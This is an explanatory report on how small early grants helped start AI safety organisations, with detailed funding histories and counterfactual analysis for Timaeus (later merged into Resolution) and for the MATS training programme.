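# Small early grants to AI safety organisations that later grew large

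## Who funds new AI safety organisations, and what a first grant can do

AI safety is research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Non-profit organisations funded by philanthropic grants do much of this work. A new organisation often begins with a seed grant, which is the first outside money that lets a person or team start and is usually under about $150,000. People in the field credit seed grants with helping to start several groups that now run on large institutional grants, including the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research, the training programme MATS and the research group Timaeus. Whether the grants deserve that credit depends on what would have happened without the money, which is harder to establish than who gave it.

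### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but its *2025 Letter from the CEO* also reports more than $200 million from other donors that year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. Its staff find most grantees through their own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by the small funding platform Manifund, which includes both published figures and its compiler's estimates. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

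Coefficient Giving's grants are usually large, even at the low end. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance gives a usual range of $200,000 to $2 million a year. In 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new organisations, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* for that call gives $200,000 to $2 million as the smallest tier. Coefficient Giving doesn't always keep to these ranges, since the bulletin also records a grant of $12,000.

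The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and anyone could apply. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants, worth just under $35 million in total. Most of the fund's managers had other jobs in the field. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* defends this as a deliberate choice, on the grounds that full-time grantmakers spend little time in contact with the work they fund. The managers scored each proposal and funded those with a high enough average score.

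*April 2023*, the LTFF's report on its previous sixteen months (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), records 327 grants and a median response time of 29 days. The fund's managers accepted 37% of applications, or half of those that passed an initial screening. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so it indirectly helped fund the small grants LTFF made that year.

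The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is between these two in size. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed it since 2019, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. It has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants so far, according to Manifund's reading of the fund's own figures. Most of this goes out in rounds, through a procedure called the S-process. Recommenders rank the applicants, and each funder decides how much weight to give each recommender. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. SFF also offers Speculation Grants for applicants who cannot wait for a round. About 40 volunteers now award these throughout the year, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.

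Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, runs a regranting programme that lets one person decide on a grant. It gives donors' money to chosen individuals (regrantors), many of them working researchers, to grant at their own discretion. Manifund checks that each grant is legal and fits its mission before it is made. The programme launched with about $2 million and 14 regrantors. Two years later, Manifund (2025) described regrantor budgets of $100,000 and up and seed grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and said that grantees could receive the money within a week of a regrantor's recommendation.

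Most regrants are smaller than that range suggests. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 of them from April 2025 to June 2026. About half were for $5,000 or less, and only 20 reached $25,000. Some of the bigger ones went to organisations that were already well known, such as Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong. The programme's total therefore overstates what it has spent on starting things.

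Dividing money by number of grants gives a rough idea of how far apart the four funders are:

| Funder | Period | Money | Grants | Mean grant | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (two funds that cover AI) | 2025 | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million | Manifund |
| SFF | 2025 | $34.3 million | 88 | $390,000 | Manifund |
| LTFF | 2017–2026 | just under $35 million | over 820 | about $43,000 | EA Funds |
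| Manifund regranting | 2023 to mid-2026 | $5.1 million | 331 | about $15,000 | Manifund |

### Why large funders rarely make $25,000 grants

EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs at all, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size. EA Funds was raising money for the LTFF's successor when it wrote this, so it had a reason to stress the gap. But the large funders' own accounts also suggest there is one. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do, and its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says the same of the whole field, where a tiny number of advisers vet opportunities for dozens of philanthropists.

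If Coefficient Giving had paid out its $351 million of 2025 in $25,000 grants, it would have made about 14,000 of them. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams as of November 2026, so each would have had to handle about 325 grants in the year. That is about as many as the entire LTFF paid out in the sixteen months to April 2023. A small grant takes less checking than a large one, but not eighty times less. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, seems to have drawn the same conclusion, since Manifund reports that it rarely considers grants below $200,000.

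Reading applications takes time too, including the ones that are rejected. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000 on a new public database of projects. The round drew 581 applications and funded 33 of them, at about $30,000 each.

New teams are hard to evaluate quickly. A funder in a hurry relies on existing evidence, such as published research or a programme that has run once, and a three-week-old team has neither. Project Tailwind accepts founders who have not yet set up a legal entity, but it still asks the promising ones for their track record. Small funders judge the person instead. Manifund tells its regrantors to "fund people, not projects" and to look for those people in their own networks, where a larger funder is unlikely to have looked.

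The LTFF's grants to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner show the same approach over several years. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explains in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he was never very excited by the directions Turner chose. He kept recommending the grants because the work was good and had taught him more than he expected. The fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2020 and again in 2021, then $31,500 in 2022. In 2023 it approved $220,000 for Turner, who by then had a track record that the earlier grants had helped to fund.

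A large funder can still move early when the founder is already famous. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation.

A shortage of founders may limit new AI safety organisations more than a shortage of money. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from December 2025, says that nobody is working on most of the useful projects the funder can think of, mainly because funders do not receive promising applications. EA Funds agrees that good founders are rare but thinks their number depends partly on how risky it is to try, since most people must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. The disagreement is about how easily would-be founders give up. A particular seed grant changes little if the good ones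 are determined enough to find money elsewhere, but it can change a lot if many are hesitant. EA Funds gives no figures for how many people have founded something because of early funding.

### Four effects of a seed grant

The most a seed grant can do is bring an organisation into existence. For example, two researchers with an idea for a course and three months of savings might use a $25,000 grant to run a pilot that grows. Without the grant, they would have dropped the plan.

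A first grant can also simply let a team start sooner. For example, a team waiting up to three months for an answer from Coefficient Giving gets a regrant within a week and begins in March instead of June.

A first grant may bring an organisation to the attention of other funders. For example, a programme officer at a large foundation might read a regrantor's public note about a group that nobody there had heard of, and invite it to apply.

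Finally, the grant can keep the founder in the field even if the project fails. For example, a graduate with six months' pay might turn down a job in finance, close the project after a year, and then join another AI safety group.

A grant can do well on one of these counts and poorly on another. In February 2022 the LTFF gave $200,000 to the three founders of Manifold Markets, a website for betting play money on future events. Linchuan Zhang, who investigated the application, wrote that the grant was at the time an investment in the people and the team rather than in prediction markets as such. Zhang expected that without it the three engineers would be earning money to donate, or doing something less useful. By June 2023 Zhang had become less sure what the grant had achieved overall. One of the three, Austin Chen, founded Manifund that same year and so became a seed funder himself. Judging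 the grant only by the betting site would leave this out, although nobody can say whether Chen would have become a funder without the LTFF.

### Counterfactual effect and replaceability

The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. This depends largely on replaceability, the chance that another funder would have paid for the same thing instead.

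Suppose a small fund gives a project $50,000, when there was a 60% chance that another funder would have given the same amount three months later, and the founders would have given up without either grant. There is then a 40% chance that the project exists because of the small fund's grant. There is a 60% chance that the project only got its money three months sooner, and that the other funder has $50,000 to spend elsewhere. In that case, the grant's value also depends on how the other funder uses that money. Grantmakers say that the first donor's money "funges" against the second's. Manifund prefers its regrantors to avoid this by funding projects that Coefficient Giving does not know about. It allows exceptions because Coefficient Giving sometimes knows about a good project but misjudges it or cannot support it for reasons of reputation.

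How replaceable a grant is also changes over time, sometimes quickly. When the LTFF began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. In 2022 the Future Fund, whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave away about $100 million through regrantors in six months, so rejected applicants could apply elsewhere. FTX collapsed that November. The LTFF then raised its standard, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new one. Small grants have since become plentiful again. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, had made 1,276 small grants by 1 November of that year. A first grant from early 2023 was therefore probably harder to replace than one of the same size a year earlier or three years later.

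### Why coming first is weak evidence

EA Funds writes that many great organisations and people "have received their first check" from the LTFF. Every organisation that grew large had a first funder, so coming first doesn't show that a grant contributed to the growth.

The fact that a first grant came before later ones is weaker evidence that it led to them than it seems, for two reasons. First, seed funders try to pick people who will succeed, and later funders could see whatever persuaded the first one, such as a strong paper or a respected mentor. The first grant and the later ones can then share a cause without the first leading to the others. Second, people tell the story of a first grant mainly when it ends well, and EA Funds expects most early grants to return little or nothing.

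A small grant sometimes comes before a large one mainly because of how the funder's application process works. A Speculation Grant guarantees that an applicant can enter SFF's next main round, and over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. Nearly every organisation with a large SFF grant from those rounds will therefore have had a small one approved first, so we can learn almost nothing from that order about what the small grant did.

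To get from order to cause takes evidence about the particular organisation, and four questions bring most of it out:

- Who paid first? The answer needs a date and an amount, and where possible the original source of the money, since a small fund may have been spending a large funder's donation. A founder's earlier stipend or a university post can also turn out to have come before the grant that gets the credit.
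- What other applications were pending? If a larger funder was about to say yes, the seed grant mostly bought time. If every other application had failed, its claim to have made the organisation possible is much stronger.
- What would the founders otherwise have done? Some would have worked unpaid for a few months and applied again. Others had a PhD place or a job offer, and a founder who would have done equally useful work elsewhere makes the counterfactual effect smaller even when the organisation would never have existed.
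- What did later funders say they relied on? A later funder may name the earlier grant, or the first funder's written assessment, as a reason for its own decision. More often it will point to research or a pilot, and then what matters is whether the seed money paid for that work.

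## Timaeus: a six-month research project that joined a $160 million organisation

Timaeus was a non-profit research group that studied how structure forms inside neural networks during training. It began as a six-month project, which four Manifund regrantors funded with about $143,000 in summer 2023. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, a new organisation with a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review written for Manifund, Richardson counts the 2023 grant among the programme's best but thinks Timaeus would probably have raised its later money anyway.

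### The idea behind the project

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on its training data. The trained network usually works, but nobody can tell what it has learned just by reading the weights. Interpretability researchers try to find out, mostly by analysing networks after training. In developmental interpretability, researchers instead study the network during training and try to observe each internal structure as it forms, much as a biologist learns about organs by watching an embryo grow.

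The approach takes its mathematics from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. Classical statistics assumes that every setting of a model's parameters gives different predictions. Models that break this assumption, including neural networks, are called singular. For example, one simple model multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its predictions depend only on the product ab, so the settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) give identical predictions, and the best settings form a curve instead of a single point.

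The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how fast the region of good settings shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. The settings whose loss is within ε of the best fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ. In a classical model, λ is half the number of parameters. For the model with a and b, λ is ½ rather than 1, because moving along the curve changes nothing and the model is only as complex as one with a single parameter. Researchers can take the same measurement around the weights a network has reached at some point in training, and they call the result the local learning coefficient.

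The coefficient matters because learning involves a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting against the evidence, will after n training examples favour the region of settings with the lowest value of approximately

n × L + λ × log n

where L is the loss per example at the best point of the region. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.51, and that a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a learning coefficient 10 higher. The simple solution wins until about 9,100 examples, when 0.01n overtakes 10 log n, and from then on the learner prefers the complex one. This sudden switch is a phase transition, like water freezing at a particular temperature.

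Real training moves a single set of weights downhill and never compares whole regions, but it still sometimes shows sudden changes. The best-known example is the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. It forms during a short window of training. The founders of Timaeus conjectured that jumps like this reflect the phase transitions of the theory, and that much of a network's important structure forms during them. If they were right, someone tracking the learning coefficient might notice a dangerous capability as it formed. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares the need for such a theory to the need for a science of steam engines, which people used, with disastrous accidents, before they understood them.

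In its Manifund proposal, the team asked for six months' funding to see whether the idea was viable. It planned to finish analysing a toy model of superposition, a very small network that stores more features than it has neurons, and then do the same for induction heads. Next it would look for transitions in a range of networks whose internal workings were already partly known, and compare what formed at each transition with what was there at the end of training. It also planned a confidential assessment of whether the research could speed up AI capabilities. The team predicted in the proposal that six months would be enough to confirm the idea, but did not say what result would count against it.

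### What the research found

When Timaeus launched under its own name in October 2023, it said the strongest criticism it knew of was that, although phase transitions do occur in training, nobody yet knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment research.

A reader went further in the comments and asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in non-toy networks. S-shaped loss curves are common, but the reader suspected that many of them occur because several components are useful only together, so the loss falls once all of them have improved. A physicist would look for a change in the minimum of something like an energy, which this process would not involve.

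The team's reply distinguished dynamical transitions from Bayesian ones. In a dynamical transition, training lingers near one critical point of the loss and then moves to another. A Bayesian transition is the switch between regions in the formula above. With enough data, a Bayesian transition should underlie a dynamical one if the new point has a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient, so researchers can look for evidence of Bayesian transitions by estimating the coefficient at both points. The team had done this for the toy model of superposition. It conceded that Bayesian transitions in larger networks were "not established yet", but was reasonably confident that they exist.

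By February 2024, Timaeus had reported that its estimates of the learning coefficient were accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. These are simplified networks for which theory gives the true coefficient. The team also tracked the coefficient in two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with 3 million and 50,000 parameters. In both, it found stages of development that were not obvious from the loss. Because the changes weren't always fast when measured in training steps, the team began to call them "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions.

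This was a partial retreat on the point the reader had raised. In a second funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, written in mid-2024, the group stated more plainly that larger models do not go through the sharp transitions that smaller ones do, although the same theory applies to their stages. Richardson, who admits to only a shallow understanding of the field, writes that the research validated the existence and significance of phase transitions, which is more than Timaeus itself claimed. The first year's work showed that the learning coefficient can be measured in models far beyond toy ones and that it detects changes the loss misses, but it had not yet shown that any of this makes an AI system safer.

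The team next developed versions of the coefficient for a single part of a network or a single kind of data. They used these to track how attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) developed different functions in a language model with 3 million parameters, and found that some induction heads had partly specialised in computer code. By early 2025 the method worked on models with billions of parameters.

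Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, supported the 2024 proposal with reservations. Gleave was impressed by how well the team had executed its plans but had not evaluated the research in depth. Gleave was also wary of mathematically attractive approximations of neural networks in general, because others had turned out to explain little. Gleave disclosed being an informal adviser to Timaeus and renting it office space.

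The practical applications in that proposal had mixed results. Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, closed the project in August 2026 and reported on its four parts. The team never built the planned detector for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), although someone else succeeded with a related method. It also didn't do the jailbreaking study. It didn't publish its work on new safety evaluations in the original form, but some of the ideas went into a later paper. The work on simplicity biases led to a position paper and further research. Hoogland attributes the mixed results partly to the project receiving only a fraction of the money it asked for, and partly to priorities that changed as the research went on.

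### Who paid, and when

The Manifund grant may not have been the founders' first outside money. In June 2023 they ran a two-week summit on singular learning theory and alignment, with about 40 participants in person and 140 online. The research agenda that Manifund later funded came out of this summit. Its two announcements, *Singularities against the Singularity* and *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023), don't name a funder. Lin says the first week's tutorials would be streamed from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute that may have covered some of the cost.

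A grant list from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) includes a $20,000 Speculation Grant to "SLT Summit organizers", from Jaan Tallinn's money. That comes to $500 for each person who attended in Berkeley, so it probably didn't cover the whole cost of the event. The list gives no exact date, and the money could have arrived after the event. Hoogland calls the Manifund grant the first funding the team received "for research", which is compatible with an earlier grant for a conference.

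Richardson puts the Manifund grant at $143,200, while the group's launch announcement gives $142,000. Richardson dates it to late 2023, but the team applied soon after the summit and had the money by the October launch. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was the main funder. Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd contributed the rest.

SFF's support came later that year. Richardson puts it at $500,000, but SFF's own list has $426,000, plus $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with Tallinn as its largest funder. The two add up to $455,400.

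| When | Funder | Amount | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, exact date unclear | Tallinn through SFF, for the summit | $20,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Summer 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | Richardson |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn through SFF and Lightspeed | $455,400 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| From mid-2024 | Donors on Manifund | $80,680 | Timaeus |
| 2024 | Tallinn through SFF | $343,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
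| 2025 | Tallinn through SFF | $70,000, plus up to $206,000 in matching | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | amount not stated | Timaeus |
| 2026 | Tallinn through SFF | $369,000, plus up to $316,000 in matching | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2026 | Moskovitz through SFF | $144,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

The table leaves out some grants of unknown size. By mid-2024 Timaeus had raised $800,000, including money from the LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Subtracting the known grants from Manifund, SFF and Lightspeed leaves about $200,000 from the LTFF and the Tactical Opportunities Fund between them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, also made a grant later.

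SFF was the largest funder with published figures. Not counting the matching pledges, its four rounds of general support gave Timaeus about $1.35 million, more than nine times the Manifund grant.

### What the Manifund grant changed

Hubinger knew Hoogland unusually well for a funder, having mentored him through two stages of the MATS training programme. Kidd, another of the four regrantors, helps to run MATS. The theory was untested and the team had no record as an organisation, but Hubinger had seen months of Hoogland's work. Richardson calls this "the sweet spot for regranting", because donors benefit from knowledge that only the regrantor has.

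Part of the credit therefore belongs to the funders of MATS, which had received $316,000 from the LTFF in June 2022. Hubinger's support is also weaker as independent evidence of quality, since mentors tend to think well of their own students. By the October launch, Hubinger was also an adviser to Timaeus.

The best reason to doubt that the grant was decisive is that the team had also applied to other funders. The team wrote in its proposal that it had secured no other money but had sent similar, broader requests to Lightspeed and SFF. Both approved funding within months, and SFF gave about three times as much as Manifund. If Manifund had turned the team down and the founders had waited for SFF's decision, they would still have had enough money to begin.

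No other funding was likely to reach them sooner, though. SFF's list shows no Speculation Grant to Timaeus itself, and Lightspeed gave it nothing in the first of its two tranches. The team's existing money from Manifund may partly explain this, so it doesn't prove that both funders would have been slow otherwise. The LTFF, the other obvious place to apply, was short of cash that summer. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund had just under $1 million in reserve at the start of July 2023, after spending about $1 million a month that spring, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard.

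Hoogland makes two claims in the testimony Richardson quotes. The first is that the grant let the team start research months earlier. Hoogland was in a good position to know this, and the pending applications are consistent with it. During those months the team held a retreat in Amsterdam and a hackathon in Melbourne, hired its first research assistants and prepared a conference in Oxford.

The second claim is that the grant helped the team win later funding, because other funders could see publicly who was backing the work and why. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that it played a significant role with SFF and other grantmakers. This is harder to accept on his word alone, because SFF publishes the amounts it recommends but not the reasons for each, and the team had already applied there before Manifund paid. The people assessing the application may have read the regrantors' comments, but they could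 also see the summit and the published agenda. Hoogland also gave his testimony for an article in which Manifund asked donors to fund its next round of regranting.

A refusal would have affected some founders more than others. Daniel Murfet, who had proposed the research programme, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne with his own research group. Timaeus acknowledges that two of the papers in its first progress report were mostly or entirely finished before the October launch. These were presumably the two from 2023, on estimating the learning coefficient and on the toy model, and most of their authors were in Melbourne. The Manifund money may have helped to finish them, but this part of the research would very likely have existed without it.

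Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden had less to fall back on. Hoogland had been a research assistant and had earlier co-founded a health-technology company, while van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of a trading firm. Both could have found other work. They turned an academic research programme into an organisation with staff, and Murfet later gave up a tenured post to direct its research. Timaeus might have lost Hoogland or van Wingerden if the delay had been long enough, although neither has published anything to suggest that he was close to leaving.

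In 2024 Timaeus asked for $670,000 on Manifund and received $80,680, or 12%. It dropped some of the planned work but carried on, because SFF and others paid for most of what it needed. Manifund's money was therefore replaceable once Timaeus was established, with papers and a team of six or seven. It had neither in 2023, so it remains unclear whether the money was replaceable at the start.

The grant most likely led Timaeus to start a few months earlier. There is a smaller chance that, without it, Timaeus would never have formed or would have remained a loose collaboration around Murfet's university group. Richardson, who had a strong incentive to claim a larger effect, reaches much the same view.

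### How much of Resolution is Timaeus

Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent, combines Timaeus with researchers from AISI's alignment team. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads the research, and the directors of its research areas report to him. Of the seven named founders, Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi come from Timaeus, and Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau come from AISI.

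The two groups had already worked together, which Resolution gives as one of the main reasons for the merger. They had also been studying different parts of the same problem. Singular learning theory might show when in training an intervention would most change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't specify what that behaviour should be. The AISI team worked on scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One such method is debate, where two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Debate could specify the behaviour to aim for, but it may fail if training never reaches the honest strategies that debate theory predicts. Learning theory might help show when that would happen.

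The founders also had practical reasons for wanting a single large organisation. They want AI systems to do much of the research, which requires a lot of expensive computing. They also expect AI companies to give early access to their strongest models only to groups with good security. A single large organisation can spread the cost of security over several research programmes and is easier for a funder to support. Resolution wants to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

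Resolution's launch announcement gave an initial fundraising target of $100–150 million. Resolution later announced that Coefficient Giving had agreed to give $108 million, with another $52 million depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The often-quoted $160 million is therefore a maximum. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, and it took six weeks to go from the first conversation to confirmation.

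Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than take the kind of chance that Hubinger took on Hoogland. It has no current plans to develop people who still need substantial mentoring, and it admits that this could reduce opportunities for them. However, its base grant includes a small budget for regranting to outside research and to shared services in the field.

Timaeus supplied more than half of the named founders, but that is a poor guide to how much of the $160 million is due to it. Irving helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the standard way to train AI models to behave as people want, and the AISI team had run a £30 million funding programme for alignment research. Irving and the team could plausibly have raised a large sum without Timaeus, perhaps for an organisation that did less learning theory. Timaeus seems less likely to have been able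 to raise $108 million alone, because its largest published grant before the merger was $426,000. Resolution's announcement does not give Coefficient Giving's reasons, so we can't tell how much Timaeus's involvement mattered.

Dividing the full $160 million by the original $143,200 would give a ratio of more than 1,100 to one, far above even the 53-fold return claimed for the grant. That calculation credits Manifund with Irving's career, AISI's work, and everything that SFF and the other funders paid for in between. It also assumes that Timaeus would not have existed without Manifund, although SFF was considering an application from the same team at the time.

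## MATS: who paid for the first cohorts of a training programme

MATS is a programme that gives people new to AI safety about ten weeks of paid research under an experienced mentor. It began in 2021 at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group that studies threats to human survival. Jesse Hoogland was a MATS scholar before Timaeus began with money from individual regrantors. MATS, by contrast, had support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, which gave $195,000 at the time of the first cohort. Smaller funders contributed later.

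### How a cohort works

The first cohort was for students. Open Philanthropy described a plan for them to spend two months researching problems in AI alignment under a mentor's supervision. From the second cohort, the programme also offered talks and workshops and introduced scholars to alignment researchers in Berkeley.

MATS first stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, but the programme's subject has since widened. By the time of *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*, a grant notice from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, the programme also covered interpretability and governance. It added biosecurity in 2026.

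Scholars run their own projects. MATS says on its Manifund fundraising page that it doesn't want them to defer to their mentors more than necessary, and that they spend far more time with each other than with any mentor. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar must submit a research plan that describes a way AI could cause harm, how the project would help prevent it, and what the scholar intends to produce. Several scholars have switched mentors partway through because their interests had changed.

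A MATS cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS Selection Analysis' *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of a study of the programme's admissions. Each stream (the fellows working with a particular mentor or group of mentors) reviewed its own applications until the summer 2026 cohort, which was the first with a central review.

MATS (2026) offers fellows in its autumn cohort a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. Over ten weeks, the stipend and computing come to about $30,000 per fellow. That is as much as many seed grants, and the fellows often have no more of a track record than first-time grantees.

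### The grant of November 2021

Open Philanthropy made three grants for the first cohort, averaging $65,000 each. All three went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles money and administration for university research groups. The date, November 2021, comes from Open Philanthropy's notice of its funding for the second cohort.

No small funder is known to have paid for MATS before then, though one may have done so privately, since small funders don't disclose every grant. For example, Bergal and colleagues mention 52 LTFF grantees from 2022 and early 2023 who received $1.41 million in total and asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. But on the available evidence, the first donor to MATS was the large funder, which made a small grant itself.

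Large funders say they avoid small grants chiefly because each one takes too much staff time, but Open Philanthropy already knew the people involved here. It had supported BERI in January 2020 and SERI in January 2021, and in May 2021 it recommended another $210,000 for stipends on SERI's summer research fellowship (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship*, 2021). MATS was another short research programme from the same Stanford group, and the same charity handled the money, so there was much less to check than there would have been with three strangers who had no legal entity.

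How much work it takes to assess a small grant therefore depends heavily on what the funder already knows. A new project inside a familiar institution can get its first $65,000 from a large funder, while an equally good project elsewhere may need a regrantor who happens to know the founder. November 2021 is also a slightly arbitrary starting point, because if SERI's earlier support made MATS possible, the seed money was Open Philanthropy's January 2021 grant to SERI, made before MATS existed.

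The small first grant also let Open Philanthropy see the programme running before it committed much more. In April 2022, five months later, it recommended $1,008,127 for the second cohort, about five times the first grant. Open Philanthropy revised that figure in January 2023, so the original amount may have been different.

### How the funding grew

Most of the early money went through host organisations, including BERI and, from the third cohort, AI Safety Support, a charity that helps people enter the field. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) describes a grant of $457,380 to a third host, the AI safety company Conjecture, to provide office space and support in London for a cohort that had started in Berkeley. MATS later set up its own charity, MATS Research, which received its first large grants in June 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research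 — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). By then Open Philanthropy had committed more than $10 million to the programme through the hosts.

| Awarded | Purpose | Recipient | Amount | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First cohort | BERI | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | Second cohort | BERI | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2022 | London extension | Conjecture | $457,380 | Open Philanthropy |
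| November 2022 | Third cohort | BERI | $2,047,268 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Third cohort | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | BERI | $428,942 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | MATS programme | BERI | $2,641,368 | Good Ventures |
| Late 2023 | Winter 2023–24 cohort | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Open Philanthropy |
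| May 2024 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | Two years of the programme | MATS Research | $23.6 million | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy split its funding between hosts, so the total is easy to underestimate. The grant to BERI for the fourth cohort was only about a quarter of what it paid for that cohort. Open Philanthropy's total funding fell from $3.6 million for the third cohort to $1.7 million for the fourth.

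The grant of May 2025 was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to MATS combined. MATS's *Financial Transparency*, a list of its donors, shows a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving on 23 July 2025. That is almost exactly half of the $23.6 million grant, which would fit a schedule of two yearly payments. MATS was then supporting about 200 fellows a year, so this payment alone came to roughly $59,000 per fellow. Coefficient Giving paid another $3,629,280 that September.

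MATS has kept growing since. In the forum thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, Ryan Kidd said it was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but was raising money for larger summer and winter cohorts in 2026 and an additional autumn cohort. The autumn cohort went ahead, with dates from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and MATS now plans three cohorts a year. OpenAI also became a donor in March 2026, giving MATS access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, which MATS values at $120,000.

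### What the small funders paid for

The LTFF's largest known contribution to MATS was $316,000 in June 2022. This came two months after Open Philanthropy's grant for the second cohort, which suggests that it was for the same cohort. If so, the LTFF provided up to a quarter of that cohort's known funding. Open Philanthropy, which was already paying for most of the programme, indirectly provided about $142,000 of the $316,000, based on its share of the LTFF's budget that year.

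In October 2022 the LTFF made a second grant, of about $27,000, for managing the first two cohorts. The grant was retroactive, meaning it paid for work already done, although in a list of grants it looks like early funding because it is small and mentions the first cohort. It could have helped bring about the first cohort only if whoever managed the programme had counted on being paid later, and there is no sign of that.

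The retroactive grant may still have been useful. It could have helped to keep an experienced manager who could have worked elsewhere, and it may have encouraged other people to start projects before they had a full salary. It also suggests that someone ran the first two cohorts for little or no pay. If so, the organisers were also early funders of MATS, because they gave up income they could have earned elsewhere, which a list of grants doesn't show.

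The LTFF's grants to individual scholars filled a clearer gap. Scholars who ended a cohort with a promising but unfinished project had no more stipend and usually no employer, so the LTFF gave some of them several months' salary to continue. These were the grants a large funder is worst placed to make, because each was small and depended on a judgement about one person. The LTFF was better placed because its part-time managers were often researchers themselves, and scholars could name a mentor who had just watched them work for two months.

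Open Philanthropy later paid for the same thing through grants that covered groups of people. In October 2024 it gave AI Safety Support $709,567 so that up to ten mentors and scholars could continue their research, according to Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's database. That is about $71,000 each if all ten places were filled. Two months later it gave $660,000 for project costs in the winter 2024–25 cohort, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024). In March 2025 it gave another $2,321,550 to extend that cohort's projects, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*.

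Grants like these let Open Philanthropy assess MATS once instead of examining every scholar. Individual extension grants from the LTFF were therefore probably harder to replace in 2022 than in 2025. A scholar the LTFF turned down in 2022 might have had to take another job, but one turned down in 2025 could hope for a place in an extension MATS already had money for.

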